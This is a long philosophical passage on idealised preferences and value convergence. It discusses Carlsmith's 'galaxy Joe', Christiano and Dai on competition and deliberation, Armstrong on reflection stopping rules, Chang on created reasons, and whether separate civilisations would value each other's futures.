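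When λ is below 1/2, the payoffs give Giovanni no reason to adopt one pure worldview over the other, so two runs from the same start can end in opposite worldviews. In either end state, he values that worldview's action at 1 and the other's at −3. Judging only by his present worldview, he values both actions at −1. He agrees to the change anyway because he gives weight to how he will judge the actions afterwards.

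The lasting compromise is also fragile, because it requires the two worldviews to value the compromise exactly equally. Liu shows that if every action that could ever be optimal has a single worldview that values it most, then any stationary equilibrium that exists eventually leads to a pure worldview, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. A tiny difference in how much the two worldviews value the compromise would be enough to end it, though the smaller the difference, the longer Giovanni is likely to keep compromising first. So a Giovanni with λ = 0.7, who would refuse to become wholly partial tomorrow, may still have a distant successor who is wholly partial or wholly impartial.

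Liu also proves that experienced utility, the value of each action as judged by the worldview held at the time, converges to a limit. Without randomisation, the discounted total of present and future experienced utility never falls over time, although experienced utility in a single period may. This does not show that Giovanni keeps becoming better off, because any increase is measured by the later self's standards, and Liu warns that the result does not rank policies that produce different preferences. The model also requires a common scale for different worldviews, because adding a constant to one worldview's scores can change which worldview the consumer chooses.

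In this model, the only benefit a self gets from a worldview is a more favourable assessment of its own future actions, and it never discovers that a worldview was mistaken. The model therefore describes self-persuasion more closely than it describes learning.

### Whether deliberation needs competition

In 2021 Christiano described a version of isolation for real people. He argued that competition pushes people to become whoever can win a fight and to adopt whatever ideas spread best, while deliberation lets them become who they want to be. If two rivals agreed to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted, they would have to give up any economic growth that could give one of them an advantage. He suggested that they instead let trustworthy AI systems earn money and protect them while they deliberated at their own pace. Once they knew what they wanted, they could direct the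 systems accordingly.

Christiano did not expect a clean separation, since Alice and Bob would still have to talk and could manipulate each other. They might also deliberate so slowly that one becomes far more powerful before they reach any agreement. They would then have lost the chance to promise each other fair treatment before either knew who would win. Christiano also accepted that competition checks people's thinking, and he found the prospect of losing that check frightening, but on balance he favoured the separation.

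Wei Dai objected that human deliberation may have got as far as it has only because of competition. European Enlightenment standards of argument spread largely through conquest, and because other peoples adopted them to avoid being conquered or to live as well as their rivals. Dai expects standards to drift without that pressure. People use beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence, and beliefs can change as aimlessly as fashions in clothes. New technology can also disrupt old standards, as he thinks cable news and social media have done. In the past, some groups happened on good standards and outcompeted the rest, but without competition nothing would correct the drift.

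Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent decline, and that when societies do slide backwards, violence and insecure property usually play an essential part. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence about the far future, but pointed to what he considered severe decline in current public debate. Dai thought bad deliberation could easily lead to the loss of more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss, which would preserve about 5 per cent of the total value, but would do little about most of the second.

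Neither had a way to test these numbers. Dai's history shows that competition spread some good standards, but it can also spread propaganda. The drift he describes is still a serious problem for separate runs, because random changes of fashion would lead them to different conclusions for reasons unrelated to the merits of any view, and each might endorse its own. Giovanni would escape this kind of drift if he were alone, since he would have nobody to impress, but if he brings in a few hundred companions to keep himself sane, they may start signalling to one another.

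Christiano suggested that a careful deliberator could imitate the discipline of competition by noticing which of his choices would make him lose to rivals and asking whether he endorsed them anyway. Giovanni could do that alone, to the extent that he could imagine the rivals. Christiano also proposed keeping safer forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. This would require people who could compare states, and therefore contact that isolated runs do not have.

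## Whether the starting self should accept a strange result

Suppose Giovanni's centuries in the room go well by every test the designers can think of, and he comes out wanting something that today's Giovanni cannot understand. It is unclear whether today's Giovanni should want it too. Carlsmith discusses this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, with himself as the starting self.

### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

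Rosati doubted that a fully informed adviser would still speak for the person advised. Carlsmith thinks a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-travelled human, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with an optimal brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in enormously complex patterns, computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

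Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake. Joe knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But the man who was brainwashed into caring about paperclips could also have known beforehand that he would agree with his later self, so Joe cannot tell from this whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

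If value did not depend on anyone's attitudes, either Joe or galaxy Joe would be right, even if Joe could not find out which. On the idealised-preference view, galaxy Joe is right about what is valuable for Joe only if the correct idealisation procedure produced him. Joe therefore needs to know what makes a procedure correct.

Joe could avoid the problem if his values were written down somewhere. Carlsmith contrasts human beings with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a particular place in its software. An engineer could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the instruction had stayed the same. But the engineer could also learn Clippy's values by reading the instruction, so would not need idealisation. Human beings have a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into definite values. Nobody can require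 the procedure to leave Joe's real values unchanged, because on this view his real values are whatever it produces.

### A persuasive novel and a bliss machine

Much smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now regards reading it as close to brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think she had discovered a more compelling way to live. Egoism is right for her if her idealisation procedure includes the book, but altruism may be right for her if it doesn't.

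His other example is a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to think that being in the machine is the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These are the same kind of signals that people get from travel, good food or falling in love, so a critic who calls the machine's effect a distortion has to explain why those other experiences teach people something about what is good and the machine does not.

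If a skilled speaker convinces someone that two plus two is five, we can say the listener has gone astray because the conclusion is false. For values, Carlsmith instead considers testing whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion. If a pattern of pixels could convince Joe of anything, he has some reason to distrust it. But people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few regard their attachment to their own as corrupt. The test also fails to flag the novel, which may persuade people only because of its content.

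Asking instead whether people changed their minds for reasons they can state could lead us to accept the conversion to egoism and reject Denny's change of mind. The convert may be able to recite the novel's arguments, while Denny, who would give to the malaria charity if he pictured the lives at stake, may have no new argument to offer.

### Looking for a neutral procedure

A philosopher might hope to identify the right procedure without relying on anyone's attitudes, and the most natural candidate is full information. Carlsmith discusses two justifications for it. One is that information prevents mistakes about means, but most of Carlsmith's characters are not making such mistakes. Ernesto, for example, is trapped by a boulder and cannot bring himself to cut off his hand, although he knows he will otherwise die and would want himself to do it if he could reflect calmly.

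The other justification is that a fully informed person has nothing left to learn, so she has no reason to put off a decision. Carlsmith finds this attractive but doubts that it gives galaxy Joe much authority. Someone deciding whether to have a sick dog put down would not ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. A defender of full information has to explain why an enlarged human has more authority over the original than an enlarged dog would.

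Information also does not resolve conflicts between ultimate aims. People who hold the idealised-preference view usually accept David Hume's idea that knowing the facts can help a person get what she wants but cannot determine what she should want for its own sake. Carlsmith points out that if incomplete knowledge does not settle how to rank two ultimate aims, complete knowledge does not settle it either. Galaxy Joe would need another way to resolve such conflicts, such as a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly whose members represent different values, but he would then have to choose its voting rules.

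Carlsmith also considers borrowing methods from fields where people can check the results. If simple theories often turn out to be true in physics, perhaps people should prefer simple theories in ethics. But this has the same problem as weighing simplicity in reflective equilibrium, because on the idealised-preference view there is no independent truth about value to justify preferring simple theories.

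### Relying on present attitudes

Joe could instead use whichever kind of reflection he trusts now. Yudkowsky's proposal does this in part, since it extrapolates people towards who they already wish they were. But Joe's present attitudes towards reflection may conflict, as his other values do. Telling him to settle that conflict by the best procedure is like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting rule to choose one by voting under the best rule.

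Some defenders seem to assume that each person is already following a plan for working out their values, and that idealisation only completes it. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a plan. The kind of moral parliament a person would set up might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast, and so might their judgment about which choice of parliament best represented their real plan.

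Even a definite preference for one procedure could be mistaken. Suppose Joe favours a certain form of reflective equilibrium and then learns that it would lead him to give up his loyalty to his friends. He may reasonably take this as evidence against the method, but not if the method has authority simply because he favours it. Such mistakes are easier to see in other people. A man might prefer a procedure that locks in his false beliefs early, or one that starts with him staring at the persuasive pixels. Saying that he would reject his procedure if he knew better appeals to his idealised attitudes.

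### Why approval by the end state proves little

The remaining option is to use the procedure that a person would choose after idealisation. This is circular, because what she would choose depends on which idealisation she has gone through. Let V(P) be the procedure she would choose after going through procedure P. A philosopher could try to escape the circle by accepting any P for which V(P) = P, meaning that she would choose P again after completing it. The entries below are invented for the altruist.

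| Procedure P | What she would choose afterwards, V(P) | Does V(P) = P? |
|---|---|---|
| Read widely but avoid the novel | Read widely but avoid the novel | Yes |
| Read everything, including the novel | Read everything, including the novel | Yes |
| Spend a year in the bliss machine | Spend a year in the bliss machine | Yes |
| Think quietly for a year | Read widely but avoid the novel | No |

Three procedures pass the test, and they lead to altruism, egoism and the pursuit of bliss. The year of quiet thought fails because it leaves her believing that she should have read more. So a procedure can fail because it makes a person modest, while one that removes all her doubts can pass.

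Carlsmith explains that a procedure can easily win the approval of the person who goes through it, because she judges it by the values it gave her, as the brainwashed man did. Her judgment need not depend on how the procedure worked, so she could be as grateful for brainwashing as for a good education.

Someone could, however, come to value honesty so highly that she condemned the lies that had made her value it. Her disapproval would tell us more than approval usually does. Suppose Joe would trust half of the procedures available to him if he examined them closely, and that 95 per cent of these and 90 per cent of the others end in approval. Learning that galaxy Joe approves of his own history would raise the probability that Joe would trust the procedure from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent, while learning of galaxy Joe's disapproval would lower it to about 33 per cent.

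Elizabeth Harman argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) that later approval of a choice can be reasonable and still fail to justify it. Her clearest case is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad that it exists. Harman sees nothing wrong with that attitude, but still thinks the girl should wait. If she waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad that she waited, so her predicted gladness would support both decisions.

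Harman's explanation is that reasonable preferences depend partly on whom one loves, and the girl does not yet love either child. Beliefs may be different. They always aim at the truth, so it can make sense to adopt the belief one expects to hold later with better evidence. Preferences have no such single aim. By the same reasoning, galaxy Joe could be right to love his machines, given what he has become, even if Joe has no reason to love them now.

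Harman's argument does not show that Joe should choose the puppies. Harman thinks waiting would be better in ways that the girl should already care about, so she can say that the girl should wait. Someone who holds the idealised-preference view has to say whether "better" refers to the girl's present values or her idealised ones. If it refers to her idealised values, they have to again choose a procedure for idealising them.

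Harman also considers a stricter principle, on which a person should do something if she would prefer to have done it whether or not she actually does it, but leaves open whether it is correct. This principle would not help the altruist decide whether to read the novel, because she will be glad of either choice once she has made it. Christiano's small steps at least each require approval from the preceding self, whom the step has not yet changed.

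### Errors that end a reflection early

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong finds the same weakness in reflective equilibrium, coherent extrapolated volition and several designs for AI systems that modify themselves. In each case, the stopping rule is self-referential. A person who reflects on her morality stops when she no longer wants to change it. Her original values determine where she starts but not whether she has finished. If an extrapolation of humanity's wishes went badly, Armstrong says, we would know only that the result was coherent and included no desire for further extrapolation.

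He adds that errors tend to end a reflection too soon, because a person who stumbles into a stable state stays there. His example is someone who wants to preserve human cultures and also wants individuals to be free. Balancing the two is difficult, and dropping one is much easier. Once she has dropped one, she is unlikely to bring it back, since she no longer cares about it.

A simple model shows how accidents alone could do this. Suppose she divides ten points of concern between the two values, with six for freedom and four for cultures, and each error moves one point from one value to the other at random. A value that reaches zero never returns. On average, it takes 24 errors to eliminate one of the values. In 40 per cent of runs she loses freedom, the value that mattered more to her at the start. In every run she ends up satisfied, with a coherent morality. Someone who noticed her errors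 could restore the balance, so the model describes careless reflection better than careful reflection.

Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: making fewer errors, specifying most of the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognise bad end states. Anyone who could specify the right values in advance would have little need for reflection. One reader suggests pursuing the last remedy by requiring that a morality never become simpler, and Armstrong recalls proposing something similar. Another reader describes a person who believes in different rules for people of different races. Adopting a single set of rules for everyone would make this person's morality simpler, but few would call that a corruption.

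Other readers question whether people should want a stable end state at all, since societies have never reached one and people's values change with their surroundings. They suggest that we decide how we would like our values to change instead of where we would like them to end up. That would remove the need for an end state's approval, but people would still have to say which changes were acceptable, with the same three places to look for a standard.

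### Hoping for convergence and tolerating its absence

A defender of the idealised-preference view can hope that the choice of procedure does not matter because all versions of Joe who really understood the world would want nearly the same things, whatever order they learned about it in. Carlsmith says that this would be convenient but does not assume it. Some of Freivogel's simulated agents reached different equilibria from the same starting commitments, which is a reason for caution. Agreement would not rule out corruption either, since Carlsmith mentions the possibility that every version of Joe might be corrupted by the same dangerous idea on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take.

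The defender can also accept that there are many end states. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have. Likewise, Joe's possible idealised selves may disagree about much and still share many verdicts. Hardly any of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so those would be real mistakes for Joe. Carlsmith adds that Joe might reasonably prefer the world that any of these selves would create to the one he would create without further reflection.

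This reply preserves many prohibitions, but neither of the two worlds Joe must choose between is obviously monstrous. His idealised selves might even agree with one another against him. Suppose three galaxy Joes have three different incomprehensible projects. Each values his own project at 100, the other two at 0 and the puppies at 1. A fair draw among the projects is worth about 33 to each, so all three would prefer the draw to the puppies. Joe understands only the puppies, so he would have to trust their shared verdict about projects that none of them could explain to him.

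The reply also applies only to "remotely plausible" idealised selves. Enough blows to the head or rewiring of his brain could turn Joe into a person who maximises suffering, and Carlsmith excludes such a person. Most people would agree with the exclusion, but they are relying on their present views about which changes count as improvements.

### The ghost civilisation

Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers whose advice a person may reject. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and replay history with changes. The ghost has unlimited patience but is not much cleverer than he is, and it cannot alter its own mind. He trusts it partly for that reason. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

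He then gives the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself, bring in any people it likes, create new creatures, experiment with strange kinds of mind and build a civilisation. Some copies explore while others supervise them in case they go wrong. When the ghosts have done as much of this as they want, they report what they value. A commenter suggests that the supervisors lock the explorers in a room to pursue a risky line of thought, and read their conclusions only if all of them pass a lie-detector test while denying that they met a dangerous idea. This would catch explorers who knew that something had corrupted them, but not one who had become an egoist in the room and sincerely believed that the change had done it good.

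If Carlsmith tries to define his values by what the ghosts conclude, all the earlier problems return, because different ghost civilisations might reach different conclusions. If he treats them as advisers, he can still learn from them and admire their caution and compassion, and picturing them can strengthen values he already holds. He would defer to them readily at first but trust them less as they became more alien, and eventually he would have to decide whether to put their values above his own. By then, he thinks, answering would be "increasingly an act of creation" rather than discovery.

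This position lets Joe choose the puppies. It would also let him reject a result that every procedure produced. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that this would be one more fact about the friend, who could decide how to respond to it.

Carlsmith also argues that someone has to make a choice without following an existing standard. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do. But she would try to do what she should do, so she still has no answer. He acknowledges that this circle may not arise if idealisation depends on desires, because people have desires without having to choose them. The argument therefore shows a need for such a choice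 only on some versions of the view.

A commenter objects that nobody can choose advisers from outside their own history: "you just kinda get the ghosts you get." Different ways of choosing whom to consult will also lead to different decisions. Carlsmith agrees that the ghosts do not solve the problem of divergence, but says that a person who takes responsibility for the decision no longer needs one set of ghosts to define the right answer in advance.

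### Whether such choices are arbitrary

If Joe is not trying to meet any standard when he chooses the puppies, he might as well have tossed a coin. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply, but says a creative choice at least differs from picking between two identical bales of hay, because the chooser is not indifferent. But Joe could care a great deal about both worlds and still have no reason to choose one over the other.

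Carlsmith takes the terms "passive" and "active" for this contrast from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has developed the active side in more detail. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, rejects the common view that rational people only recognise and respond to reasons they are given. She thinks they can also create reasons by committing themselves to treating some fact as a reason, much as someone can stipulate a meaning for a made-up word. Two people who are equally good with numbers may start with equal reasons to become accountants. If one of them commits herself to treating this talent as a reason to become an accountant, she then has more reason than the other to become one.

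Chang uses this to answer a version of the coin-toss charge. On the common view, people often have sufficient reason for several ways of spending their time, and they just pick one. If so, a machine could make all those picks at random, and a whole life would be a toss-up. In Chang's account, a person who commits herself becomes someone who has most reason to live as she does.

The commitment explains why her later choices are not arbitrary, but it does not explain itself. Chang accepts that creating reasons is "not itself a reason-based activity", and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to call it a mistake. She denies that people can create reasons just as they please, and defends this denial in other work. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, she argues that the common view wrongly assumes that values and reasons are fundamentally like the rest of the world. If she is right, it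 may be a mistake to demand some earlier fact that settles each commitment.

Carlsmith can use only part of this defence. In the version of her view that Chang favours, reasons that don't depend on anyone's desires first narrow the options, and commitment then decides among the rest. She contrasts this with existentialism, which she reads as denying that any reasons exist before people choose. Carlsmith calls his own position closer to existentialism than people often admit, and he doubts that there are reasons independent of people's attitudes. That leaves only Joe's present concerns to narrow his options. They rule out torturing cats, but they pull him both towards the puppies and towards trusting wiser minds than his own.

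Joe's choice is therefore partly arbitrary. It is not random, since it expresses something he cares about, but another Joe with the same concerns could commit himself to the machines without making a mistake. This matters little when someone chooses a career, but it matters more when Joe decides what kind of world other people will live in, because a created reason, as Chang describes it, is a reason only for the person who creates it.

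### An interim theory

Wei Dai, commenting on *On the limits of idealized values*, suggested that the idealised-preference view is only an "interim meta-ethics", a placeholder until someone works out what morality really is. He compared it to the view that people should believe whatever their idealised selves would believe about mathematics. That might have been a useful rule when people were more confused about mathematics, but few would choose it now that more direct accounts are available.

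Carlsmith replied that he had once held the view partly for this reason. Following one's idealised attitudes would lead to the truth under internalist realism, would be a person's best chance of finding it under externalist realism, and would be correct by definition under the idealised-preference view. He later lost confidence in this argument because it depends on "do your idealization procedure" being a definite instruction.

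Dai and Carlsmith's discussion of status shows how much the instruction leaves open. Dai described morality as partly a tool for cooperation, partly a weapon against rivals and partly a game that people play for status, and he asked whether an idealised self would still face those pressures. Carlsmith answered that his ghost would begin with his own desire for status, but that it would stand outside society, and seeing the whole world would probably make it care less about what happened to Carlsmith in particular. Dai saw no reason to imagine his own idealised self that way unless some fact about value required it.

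Dai also thinks that Carlsmith is too quick to reject realism. Carlsmith objects that realists cannot explain why people's beliefs about value would match independent truths. Dai considers this weak evidence against realism, because there may be an explanation that humans are not clever enough to have found. If he is right, Joe's decision about the puppies could be a mistake even though it felt like an act of creation, and Joe would have a reason to keep both worlds possible while he thought further.

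## Separate civilisations judging each other's futures

Joe and galaxy Joe could not agree on which world was better even though they started as the same man, and civilisations that evolved on different planets would start as different species. Suppose two such civilisations never make contact, and each reflects for as long as it likes before building the future it thinks best. The off-diagonal entries in a table like Giovanni's would give the share of achievable value that each civilisation sees in the other's future. These entries matter to people who think about the very long term because they affect how bad it would be if humanity died out and another civilisation took its place.

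### Convergence, early conditions and drift

An undated draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, describes how the values of civilisations might develop if they avoid extinction, permanent collapse and an early dictatorship by AI. The civilisations might all end up with roughly the same preferences, or their final preferences might depend on the conditions in which the civilisations first developed, or might be more or less random. The draft counts final preferences as dependent on early conditions only if knowing the conditions would help someone predict the preferences. If differences too small to measure at the start determine the result, as they do with the weather, the draft counts the result as random.

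Imagine twenty planets, ten with civilisations descended from apes and ten with civilisations descended from something like bees. If values converge, all twenty agree in the end. If early conditions determine values, the ape planets agree with one another and the bee planets hold a different view. If values drift at random, which is an extreme case of path dependence, two ape planets disagree as much as an ape planet and a bee planet do. Random drift is awkward for anyone who would prefer humanity to have descendants, because our distant descendants would be no more likely than the bees' to want what we would want after reflection.

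Civilisations with the same values might still not approve of each other's futures if they disagreed about the facts. Suppose two civilisations both want to create the best possible experiences, but only one discovers an unusual state of matter that supports experiences a hundred times better than any others. The civilisation that made the discovery would rate the other's future about a hundredth as good as its own. The other would presumably be delighted to learn of the discovery, so the low rating would reflect its ignorance rather than a difference in values.

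Civilisations could also converge for bad reasons. Some preferences help a society become rich, populous or hard to conquer, and these might prevail in almost every civilisation regardless of their merits. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) includes an essay by Jim Buhler on which values space-faring civilisations are likely to have. Isolation would not prevent this convergence, because groups within each civilisation would still compete.

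### How close rivals can find each other's futures worthless

In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that losing even one of them could leave the future almost worthless. One of his examples is boredom. A powerful mind that wanted everything people want except variety might find the best experience and repeat it forever. Most people would see little value in the result, although the mind shared nearly all their values. Yudkowsky thought several such omissions, though not all, would be this damaging.

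He was mainly concerned with machines, but in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith pointed out that the same reasoning seems to apply to other people. Humans also differ in their values, and reflection might increase the differences. Anyone who thinks a machine with slightly different values would ruin the future therefore needs a reason to expect better from an equally powerful person whose values also differ slightly.

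Two theories of wellbeing that Forethought compares can illustrate the problem. One is concerned with pleasant experience and the other with satisfied preferences. The figures below are invented.

| Use of a fixed amount of resources | Pleasant experience produced | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Better health care with today's technology | 1 | 1 |
| A future optimised for pleasant experience | 1,000 | 5 |
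| A future optimised for satisfied preferences | 8 | 1,000 |

A civilisation of hedonists would rate its rival's future at 0.008 of the value of its own, and the rival would rate the hedonists' future at 0.005 of the value of its own. But the hedonists would think the rival's future eight times better than today's health care, and the rival would think the hedonists' future five times better. Whether a civilisation considers the other's future a triumph or a near-total loss depends on whether it compares that future with the present or with its own ideal.

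Two civilisations could agree about what makes a life go well but disagree about whose lives count. Suppose one cares only about biological beings and the other also cares about digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers). If the resources needed for one happy biological person could support a hundred happy digital minds, the second civilisation will create digital minds almost exclusively, and the first will find hardly anyone in that future whose life it values. The second would rate the first's future at about 0.01, because it also values biological people but could have used the same resources to support a hundred times as many digital minds. The rating could be much lower if the first civilisation used digital minds as servants. Forethought notes that designers could make such minds enjoy their servitude and never complain, and that this might still be bad.

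*Should we expect moral convergence?* mentions two theories that look even closer. Total utilitarianism ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, for each life, so an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above that level. Suppose a civilisation has enough resources for 1,000 happy moments, each worth 1, and that a moment unconnected to any other counts as a separate being. The civilisation can join moments into lives of 100 moments each, but this uses up a tenth of the resources. Let the critical level be 5.

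| | 1,000 separate moments | 9 lives of 100 moments each |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 1,000 | 900 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | 1,000 − 5 × 1,000 = −4,000 | 900 − 5 × 9 = 855 |

A civilisation of total utilitarians would create the separate moments, and it would value the critical-level civilisation's future at 900/1,000, or 0.9, times its own. The critical-level civilisation would value the total utilitarians' future at −4,000/855, or about −4.7, times its own. The total utilitarians would therefore be nearly content with the critical-level civilisation's future, while the critical-level civilisation would prefer an empty universe to theirs.

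### Replies to the fragility argument

All these examples assume that a civilisation pushes a single measure to its limit. Real civilisations might contain many groups with different aims and never optimise for anything so narrow. Forethought also suggests that people with almost any goal would acquire knowledge, build impressive things and spread life or other complex systems as a means to it. If some of these are valuable in themselves, one civilisation might find much to admire in another's future. But Forethought expects people to produce less of a good that they want only as a means than if they wanted it for its own sake. For example, someone who buys books because being well read is useful will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

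The examples also assume that value keeps rising in proportion to resources. On some moral views, there is instead an upper limit to how good a future can be, and a moderate amount of what matters achieves nearly all the possible value. Suppose a share g of a future's resources happens to serve a civilisation's values. On a linear view the future is worth g, so a share of 1 per cent is worth 0.01. On a bounded view where the future is worth 1 − e^(−1000g), the same share is worth more than 0.9999.

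Bounded views can still be hard to satisfy. They differ in how "fussy" they are, a term from Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, which includes *Convergence and Compromise*. If another civilisation's future contains none of what a view cares about, g is zero and the bound makes no difference. A bounded view may also count harms separately from benefits. Once benefits have reached their limit, adding more cannot make up for suffering, so a small amount of severe suffering might spoil an otherwise excellent future.

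The rarity of good futures is a reason for pessimism only if nothing steers a civilisation towards them. A cruder version of the fragility argument relies on this rarity alone, without comparing theories. Nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless by any plausible standard, so it would be astonishing if another civilisation happened to choose a good one. The draft on moral convergence suggests that the share of extremely good arrangements might be well below 1 in 100 factorial, a number with 158 digits. But the draft also points out that people routinely overcome odds of this kind. The chance that a shuffled pack of cards is in some particular order is 1 in 52 factorial, yet someone who looks through the pack can be almost certain of its order. Similarly, very few possible genomes code for working wings, but Forethought notes that flight evolved more than once because natural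 selection favoured it.

### What a random run is worth

Suppose we know what values we would hold after ideal reflection, and that another civilisation's run will end in those values with probability p. If it does, its future is worth 1 to us. If it does not, its future is worth c, the off-diagonal entry, which we can take to be the same for every other end state. The expected worth of the run is then

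p + (1 − p)·c.

If ten end states are equally likely and c = 0.01, a random run is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 to someone who holds one of them.

The result is less equal if 90 per cent of runs end in one view and 10 per cent in another. To those who hold the majority view, a random run is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. To the minority it is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, the same as if there were ten equally common views, because they gain nothing from the other runs agreeing with each other.

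| Chance that the run ends in our values | c = 0.9 | c = 0.01 | c = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.901 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.109 | −0.08 |

A person whose view is one of ten, but who thinks well of the other nine, expects a random run to be worth 0.91, slightly more than a member of the 90 per cent majority who finds the minority's future nearly worthless expects. How highly people value the futures that other views lead to can therefore matter as much as whether they agree. If c is negative, a random run can be worse than an empty universe, as in the bottom right-hand cell. The critical-level civilisation, which rates its rival's future at −4.7, would prefer a run to an empty universe only if it were more than 82 per cent sure that the run would end in its own values.

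If someone who does not yet know which view she will reach averages the figures, she treats each view's ideal future as equally valuable. The two views themselves provide no common scale that would justify this. On that assumption, the average in the 90/10 case is 0.9 × 0.901 + 0.1 × 0.109, or about 0.82.

The calculation also depends heavily on how often civilisations would agree and how they would judge one another's futures, and nobody knows either number. Freivogel's simulations show that careful reflection can lead to more than one result, but they don't provide estimates of these numbers.

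### A case for convergence

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in March 2024 that p might be fairly high. According to his "convergent morality thesis", more than a tiny fraction of possible minds would have roughly the same values after extrapolation, and we would also end up thinking those values good. He gives the thesis a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent when he drafted the argument two years earlier, and says the figure is not robust. The thesis does not require moral realism, because it is only a prediction about which values minds would end up with.

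Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from human reflection. People seem able to improve their moral views in predictable ways, by reaching answers and arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. He would sooner move towards the opinions of intelligent people who have thought about a question for a long time than expect them to move towards his. If he had to hand someone control of the universe, he would care more about whether that person would make a serious effort to find out what is right than about their present moral views. He holds these intuitions more strongly about ethics than about aesthetics, though less securely than about mathematics. He also holds them more strongly about people from cultures like his own, and most of his evidence about distant cultures comes from the philosophers of past centuries.

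Cotton-Barratt suggests that the logic of living together and a similar evolutionary history might lead many minds to the same values. He considers a society that values paperclips above everything and another that values staples. Both would probably forbid stealing and learn to allocate resources efficiently, since these practices would help them make more paperclips or staples. But they would still disagree about what to make. If human morality is like this, many civilisations will share the part that follows from the needs of social life, and the rest will be peculiar to humans.

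He doubts it is like this. Much of human morality may have developed because it helped people have more descendants, but he thinks reflection has already taken people beyond that purpose. That leaves him with three accounts of where human reflection leads.

| Where human reflection leads | Probability | Do humans agree with one another? | Do some aliens agree with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person ends with significantly different values | 40% | No | No |
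| Many people agree, because of peculiarities of the human mind | 15% | Yes | No |
| People reach something more universal | 45% | Yes | Yes |

Cotton-Barratt gives the middle account a low probability because it is more complicated than the others, since it requires something special about how close human minds are to one another compared with other minds. That probability seems too low. All humans share recent ancestors and have very similar brains, while aliens would have neither in common with us, so it would not be strange if agreement extended to all humans but not to aliens.

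It is also unclear how a 45 per cent chance of something universal fits with 75 per cent confidence in the thesis. Cotton-Barratt recommends heavily discounting the first account when making decisions. He reasons that if everyone's reflection ends somewhere different, even a future that people worked hard to save is unlikely to be close to ideal by his standards, so his choices matter less. Ignoring that account altogether would give 45/(15 + 45), or exactly 75 per cent, although he does not say that he reached the figure this way. But having less at stake if an account is true does not make the account less likely. The gap might also come from his suggestion that minds which never meet could arrive at a common aim by bargaining at a distance. One commenter objects that bargaining is compromise, not convergence. Cotton-Barratt is not sure that the two can be cleanly separated.

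Another commenter questions the discount, arguing that even if people's reflections end in different places, the results may resemble the cultures those people came from. A person's values may also be partly selfish, in which case his later selves would end up closer to him than strangers would. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he did not really believe the first account and so had not thought through its implications.

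Cotton-Barratt's intuitions show that people share some moral assumptions and ways of arguing, but they may share too little to reach the same result. The overlap may also come from conformity, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect of agreement within actual communities, and in that case it would not extend to a society that people have never met. The best evidence Cotton-Barratt mentions, the philosophers of earlier societies, has the same problem, because their readers inherited many of their ideas.

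Biology offers some support for the idea that convergence can happen without copying. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes independently, and birds, bats and insects each evolved wings. But light and air behave the same way for every animal, so the same design works for all of them. Rules against theft might arise repeatedly for a similar reason. It is harder to say what would lead separate civilisations to the same ultimate aims, as the makers of paperclips and staples illustrate. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, expects some convergence but thinks people often overstate it, and he considers the strongest version almost certainly false.

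### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

In its essay, Forethought also doubts that most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. It calls this outcome "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. The motivation has to be a wish to do whatever is best. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it best lacks this motivation if she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better. If such convergence were reliable, even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, because he would eventually work out what was good and want it. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of earlier drafts believed this.

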